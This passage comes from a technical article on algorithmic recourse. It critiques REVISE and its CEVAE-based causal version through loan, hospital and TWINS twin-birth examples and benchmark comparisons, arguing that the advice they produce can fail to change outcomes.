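3. If the model refuses G(z), the search moves z a small step in the direction that most reduces loss(f(G(z)), approved) + λ·c(x, G(z)).
4. Once the model approves G(z), the differences between G(z) and x become the advice.

The first term in step 3 shrinks as the model's output gets closer to approval, the second keeps the result close to the applicant's original data, and λ sets the balance between them. The decoder was trained on real records, so its output should resemble one.

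The applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20 (in thousands of dollars) and needs income + 2 × savings ≥ 130. Suppose a decoder with one latent dimension z has learned that income and savings rise together, with income 50 + 10z and savings 20 + 5z. Her score is then 90 + 20z, so the search stops at z = 2, where her income is 70 and her savings are 30. Changing only her income would require raising it to 90, and few people who earn that much have savings of only 20.

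REVISE needs no causal graph, works with any lender's model whose score changes smoothly, and avoids recommending combinations of features that nobody has. If the applicant reaches both target values, the lender will approve her, because its model uses no other features. But the decoder doesn't show whether a raise alone would also bring her savings to the target. In the earlier example where family money increased both income and savings, raising her income to 70 brought her savings to only 24, and she would have had to find the other $6,000 herself.

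Joshi and colleagues compared REVISE with the flipsets of Ustun and colleagues on the Taiwanese credit card data. For one client, the flipset raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010, which Joshi and colleagues consider unrealistic. REVISE spread the change over more features, but for a linear model it cut the total months overdue from 12 to about 1, among other changes, and a client can't change past payments. For a neural network, it set the largest bill of the last six months at 1,549 and the most recent bill at 2,060, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Across clients, REVISE changed a median of nine features, compared with two for the sparsest flipsets.

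In their appendix, raising λ a million-fold, from 0.00001 to 10, left the average distance between the client and the advice at about 3,607. If the search had caused most of that distance, a heavier penalty should have reduced it. More likely, the decoder could not reproduce a client's file exactly, so some "changes" would appear in the advice even if z had not moved.

### The version for treatments

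Joshi and colleagues argue that people also need recourse when a causal model guides the decision, because a treatment that helps on average may still fail a particular patient. Their modified method replaces the classifier with CEVAE's outcome prediction. It sets the treatment by intervention and minimises

loss(y under do(t), favourable) + λ·c(x, G(z))

The variable z is now CEVAE's inferred hidden confounder. In the hospital example, where wealth affects both who gets a drug and who recovers, the method would infer a patient's wealth, assume she gets the drug, and raise her inferred wealth until the model predicts recovery. It would then decode the new z into an area and a job, and advise her to change hers to match.

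Some features must not change, so Joshi and colleagues train a conditional CEVAE that takes these features as inputs instead of generating them. The search can then move z while the fixed features keep their recorded values.

### What it advised on TWINS

In TWINS, the treated group is the heavier twins, and 16.4% of them died within a year, so setting t = 1 still leaves many deaths to prevent. Joshi and colleagues fixed the baby's sex and birth month and let 121 encoded columns change, mostly about the parents' history and medical risks. They trained two models, one on data that showed a randomly chosen twin from each pair and one using the original benchmark's hidden confounder, the length of the pregnancy.

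| | No confounding | Hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of features changed, out of 121 | 6 | 5 |
| Average distance between old and new features | 3.11 | 2.94 |
| Average distance moved in latent space | 0.025 | 0.037 |

With confounding, the search moved about 50% further in latent space but changed the features slightly less. This is hard to interpret because the two models learned separate latent spaces, so distances in them may not be comparable.

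The paper also prints the advice for one pair. A 1 means that the risk factor is present, and a dash means no change.

| Feature | Recorded | Advice, no confounding | Advice, hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydramnios (too much amniotic fluid) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incompetent cervix | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other medical risk factors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Births before the twins | 8 | – | 1 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | – |

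Both models recommend removing three risk factors, which at least points in a sensible direction. The first also recommends that the mother acquire diabetes, and the second that she have had one earlier birth instead of eight. Earlier births cannot be undone, and adding them to the list of fixed features would have prevented that advice. The diabetes advice is stranger, and may arise because TWINS contains only pairs in which both babies weighed under 2 kg. In this group, a mother whose diabetes explains an early birth is less likely to have had a more dangerous complication, so diabetes can look protective. The decoder may also have reproduced her record badly.

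Joshi and colleagues say that the advice is impractical because of the dataset, and offer it as an illustration of how confounding changes recourse. They conclude that causal decision systems are fragile and that people should deploy them with caution. The caution is reasonable, but the evidence that confounding caused the difference is weak. Rissanen and Marttinen found that CEVAE's estimates on TWINS vary from one training run to the next, so two models could disagree about the same mother simply because they started from different random weights.

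### The advice does nothing in the model's own graph

A more basic problem would remain even if CEVAE had recovered the hidden confounder perfectly. No arrow leaves the proxies X in the graph that Louizos and colleagues assume, so an intervention on them leaves the hidden confounder Z as it was. For a patient who gets the drug and sets her features to x′,

P(y = 1 | do(t = 1), do(X = x′), her record) = ∫ p(y = 1 | t = 1, z)·p(z | her record) dz

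The right-hand side doesn't contain x′, so no change to her features can affect her chance of recovery. This conclusion about recourse is an inference from CEVAE's graph and the way REVISE uses it, and it doesn't appear in either paper.

The hospital example shows the size of the error. Living in a prosperous area matches being well off for 80% of patients. With the drug, 80% of well-off patients recover and 30% of the others. Take a patient who is not well off and lives elsewhere:

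| What happens | Her chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| She gets no drug | 20% |
| She gets the drug | 30% |
| She gets the drug and moves to a prosperous area | 30% |
| She gets the drug and becomes well off | 80% |

REVISE would change z from "not well off" to "well off", predict the 80% in the last row, decode z into a prosperous area, and recommend that she move there. If she did, she would be in the third row.

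Directly editing the recorded area produces the same kind of error. Among patients outside the prosperous areas, 40% would recover with the drug. The model's prediction rises to 70% if someone changes the field to "prosperous", but these patients' actual recovery rate stays at 40% after they move. If all of them moved, the model would predict a 70% recovery rate for the whole hospital, and the actual rate would be 55%. The hospital's next model would then learn that area no longer indicates wealth. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* warns more generally that advice that ignores causal structure can prompt large changes in behaviour that are badly aligned with the outcome.

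This failure is worse than the one in REVISE's ordinary version, where a loan applicant who reaches every value on the list gets the loan because the lender's model responds to her features. In the causal version, the outcome responds to a variable that isn't on the list, so a patient who reaches every listed value gains nothing.

### An explanation that looks like an action

REVISE's search answers a backtracking counterfactual question, a kind described in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023). An intervention overrides a variable's equation, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and traces the change back to different background conditions. For example, the backtracking statement "If she had lived in a prosperous area, she would probably have been well off" can be true even though moving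 house would not make her rich.

They illustrate the difference with images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher intensity. Asked for a more intense digit, their backtracking method makes the strokes thicker as well, while an intervention raises the intensity and leaves the strokes thin. The two methods agree when nothing lies upstream of the variable that changes. In CEVAE's graph, Z always lies upstream of the proxies, so they can disagree about every feature on REVISE's list. The causal version of REVISE mixes the two, since it intervenes on the treatment and backtracks on everything else. (Kladny and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders, so applying their distinction to CEVAE is an extension of their work.)

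Backtracking can be useful for diagnosis. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues used REVISE to change the hair colour in photographs of faces until a hair-colour classifier's prediction changed. When that classifier had been trained on data where all black-haired people were men and all blond people were women, a separate gender classifier's prediction also changed 43% of the time, compared with 17% when the training data was less skewed. (The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of the two training sets.) The search had exposed an association between hair colour and gender that the hair-colour classifier had learned. Listing such results as "recourse" encourages readers to mistake learned associations for advice about what to change.

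### When the arrow points the other way

Some features in TWINS may well be causes. For example, incompetent cervix raises the risk of early birth, which suggests an arrow from that feature to the length of the pregnancy, whereas CEVAE's arrow runs the other way. If so, treating the condition might save babies, and REVISE's recommendation to remove it could be right.

CEVAE can't determine whether wealth affects where patients live or the reverse, and it doesn't need to when estimating treatment effects. Suppose that living in a prosperous area made hospital patients well off, for example through better jobs nearby, and that wealth did not affect where they lived. With suitable probabilities, this graph fits the same records exactly, and the effect of the drug is still 0.10, because treating someone changes neither her wealth nor her area. But under this graph, moving to a prosperous area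 would raise the recovery rate with the drug from 40% to 70%. Because the direction of the arrow affects whether the advice works but not the treatment effect, a good score for CEVAE on treatment effects is no evidence that recourse computed through it works.

### Why TWINS cannot check the advice

TWINS records the outcome under both treatments, but not what the outcome would have been if the features that REVISE changes had been different. Louizos and colleagues collected the covariates for each pair, so both twins have the same values for their mother's diabetes, cervix and earlier births. The data therefore show what happens when t changes and the covariates stay the same. REVISE sets t = 1 and also changes the covariates, and nobody knows whether the same babies would have lived if their mother had not had hydramnios. This, too, is an inference from how the researchers built the dataset,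 and neither paper discusses it.

Comparing the pair with other mothers who had no hydramnios would not settle the question, because those mothers differ in other ways and the model has already learned that comparison from the same records. Joshi and colleagues' figures measure the size of the recommended changes, not whether they work. When they write that the recourse prevents a death, they mean that the trained model predicts survival.

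A proper test would need either simulated data, generated from equations the researchers write to link features to outcomes, or a trial that changes a feature, such as by randomly assigning treatment for incompetent cervix. Even then, the advice would start with an impossible step, because nobody can make the lighter twin the heavier one.

### The question this graph can answer

Plečko and colleagues define a recourse action as do(R = r), where R is a set of recorded variables. Changing Z is therefore not an action, because Z is not recorded. Changing the proxies is an action, but it has no effect on the outcome. That leaves the treatment, so a sensible recourse question in CEVAE's graph is whether do(t = 1) would give this person a high enough chance of a favorable outcome.

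Her record helps to answer it. Suppose a patient from outside the prosperous areas went without the drug and did not recover. Only 3% of such patients are well off, so if she tries the drug and everything else that affects recovery is drawn afresh, her chance is

0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 30% ≈ 32%

A second attempt without the drug would succeed about 22% of the time. If those other influences stayed the same, her chance with the drug would be between 13% and 39%, according to the bounds for a yes-or-no outcome. If a hospital required at least a 50% chance, it would have to tell her that the drug is not enough and that the model includes no other action she could take.

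To support advice about features, a model would need to treat those features as causes. Let A be the features that a person can act on and that may affect the outcome, such as smoking. The search would then be

minimise cost(a) subject to E[P(y = 1 | do(A = a), z)] ≥ threshold, averaging over p(z | her record)

The confounder inferred from her record stays fixed, and only a varies. Every feature in A is in effect a treatment, so what CEVAE requires for its one treatment is now required for each feature. Someone has to decide which features cause the outcome and which are only proxies for Z, and specify how the causes affect one another. The proxies must carry enough information about whatever confounds each feature with the outcome. For each value of a, the records must also include people with similar z who had that value, or the model's estimates will be extrapolations.

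### How later researchers classify REVISE

Researchers have since put REVISE into several different groups. Karimi and colleagues, in their survey, and Plečko and colleagues list it among methods that take actions directly from explanations, as if each feature could change independently. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) call REVISE "dependence-based" in their paper on *CARLA*, a software library for comparing recourse methods. This group sits between methods that treat features as independent and methods that use a causal model. The same paper also cites REVISE among the causal approaches. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) put it under representation learning in *RecourseBench*.

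The labels are less contradictory than they look. The search respects the correlations between features, as *CARLA* says, but Karimi and Plečko object that the resulting list is useful as advice only if a person can set each item herself. Joshi and colleagues had claimed an advantage for REVISE over flipsets, since following a flipset can change features that it doesn't list. REVISE does list related features, but it doesn't identify which of them would change on their own.

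Both benchmarks test only the version for classifiers. In *CARLA*, REVISE always found an approved vector. It made the smallest total change of any dependence-based method in three of four settings, but it and one similar method changed the most features. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the number of changed features to imprecise decoding. On census data, REVISE also changed, on average, more than one feature per person that should have stayed fixed, such as sex, age or race. The library's version had no way to keep these features fixed.

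REVISE had mixed results on plausibility, its main attraction. On census data with a neural network, only 20% of the five nearest neighbours of its suggestions had a favourable prediction, compared with 23% for the plain gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. On a credit dataset, the figures were 100% for REVISE and 58% for the gradient search.

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 methods in 2026. The table shows how often the suggested vector earned a favourable decision and its average distance from the five nearest people in the training data (lower is better). COMPAS is a dataset for predicting reoffending.

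| Dataset and model | REVISE: favourable | Wachter: favourable | REVISE: distance | Wachter: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, linear | 100% | 100% | 0.160 | 0.027 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 70% | 74% | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| Credit, linear | 94% | 100% | 0.272 | 0.170 |
| Credit, neural network | 58% | 70% | 0.243 | 0.213 |

REVISE's suggestions lay further from real people than those of the plain search in all four settings, although its autoencoder is meant to keep them close. The comparison is not conclusive, because the benchmark's team used at most 50 people per setting, did not tune the methods, and tested REVISE without its original code or data. Another autoencoder method, CFVAE, stayed much closer to the training data in all four settings but required far larger changes, so the weakness may lie more in REVISE's search or decoder than in the general idea of using an autoencoder.

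No benchmark has compared REVISE with causal methods on equal terms. Pawelczyk and colleagues left out methods that need the true causal graph, and Ahmed and colleagues plan to add causal methods later. Karimi and colleagues note that any such comparison is difficult because it is unclear whether a non-causal method should let downstream features change or count the effort of keeping them fixed.

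### Hidden confounders in recourse since 2019

Joshi and colleagues described their method as the first to offer recourse in causal models. Two years later, von Kügelgen and colleagues described theirs as the first approach to causal recourse with unobserved confounding. The second claim seems fair because their bounds concern actions on features.

Other recourse papers use similar neural networks for a different purpose. In a study of census data, *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* trains a conditional variational autoencoder for each feature, with one to five latent dimensions. Each latent variable represents the noise in one feature's equation, so none represents a shared cause of two features.

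No later paper appears to have combined CEVAE's inference of a confounder from proxies with a search over actions on features. DeCaFlow, a flow-based model that infers hidden causes while keeping the arrows between features, comes closest to supplying the model this would need. A lender using DeCaFlow for recourse would need its identification results to cover every feature the lender wanted to give advice about, not just one treatment effect.
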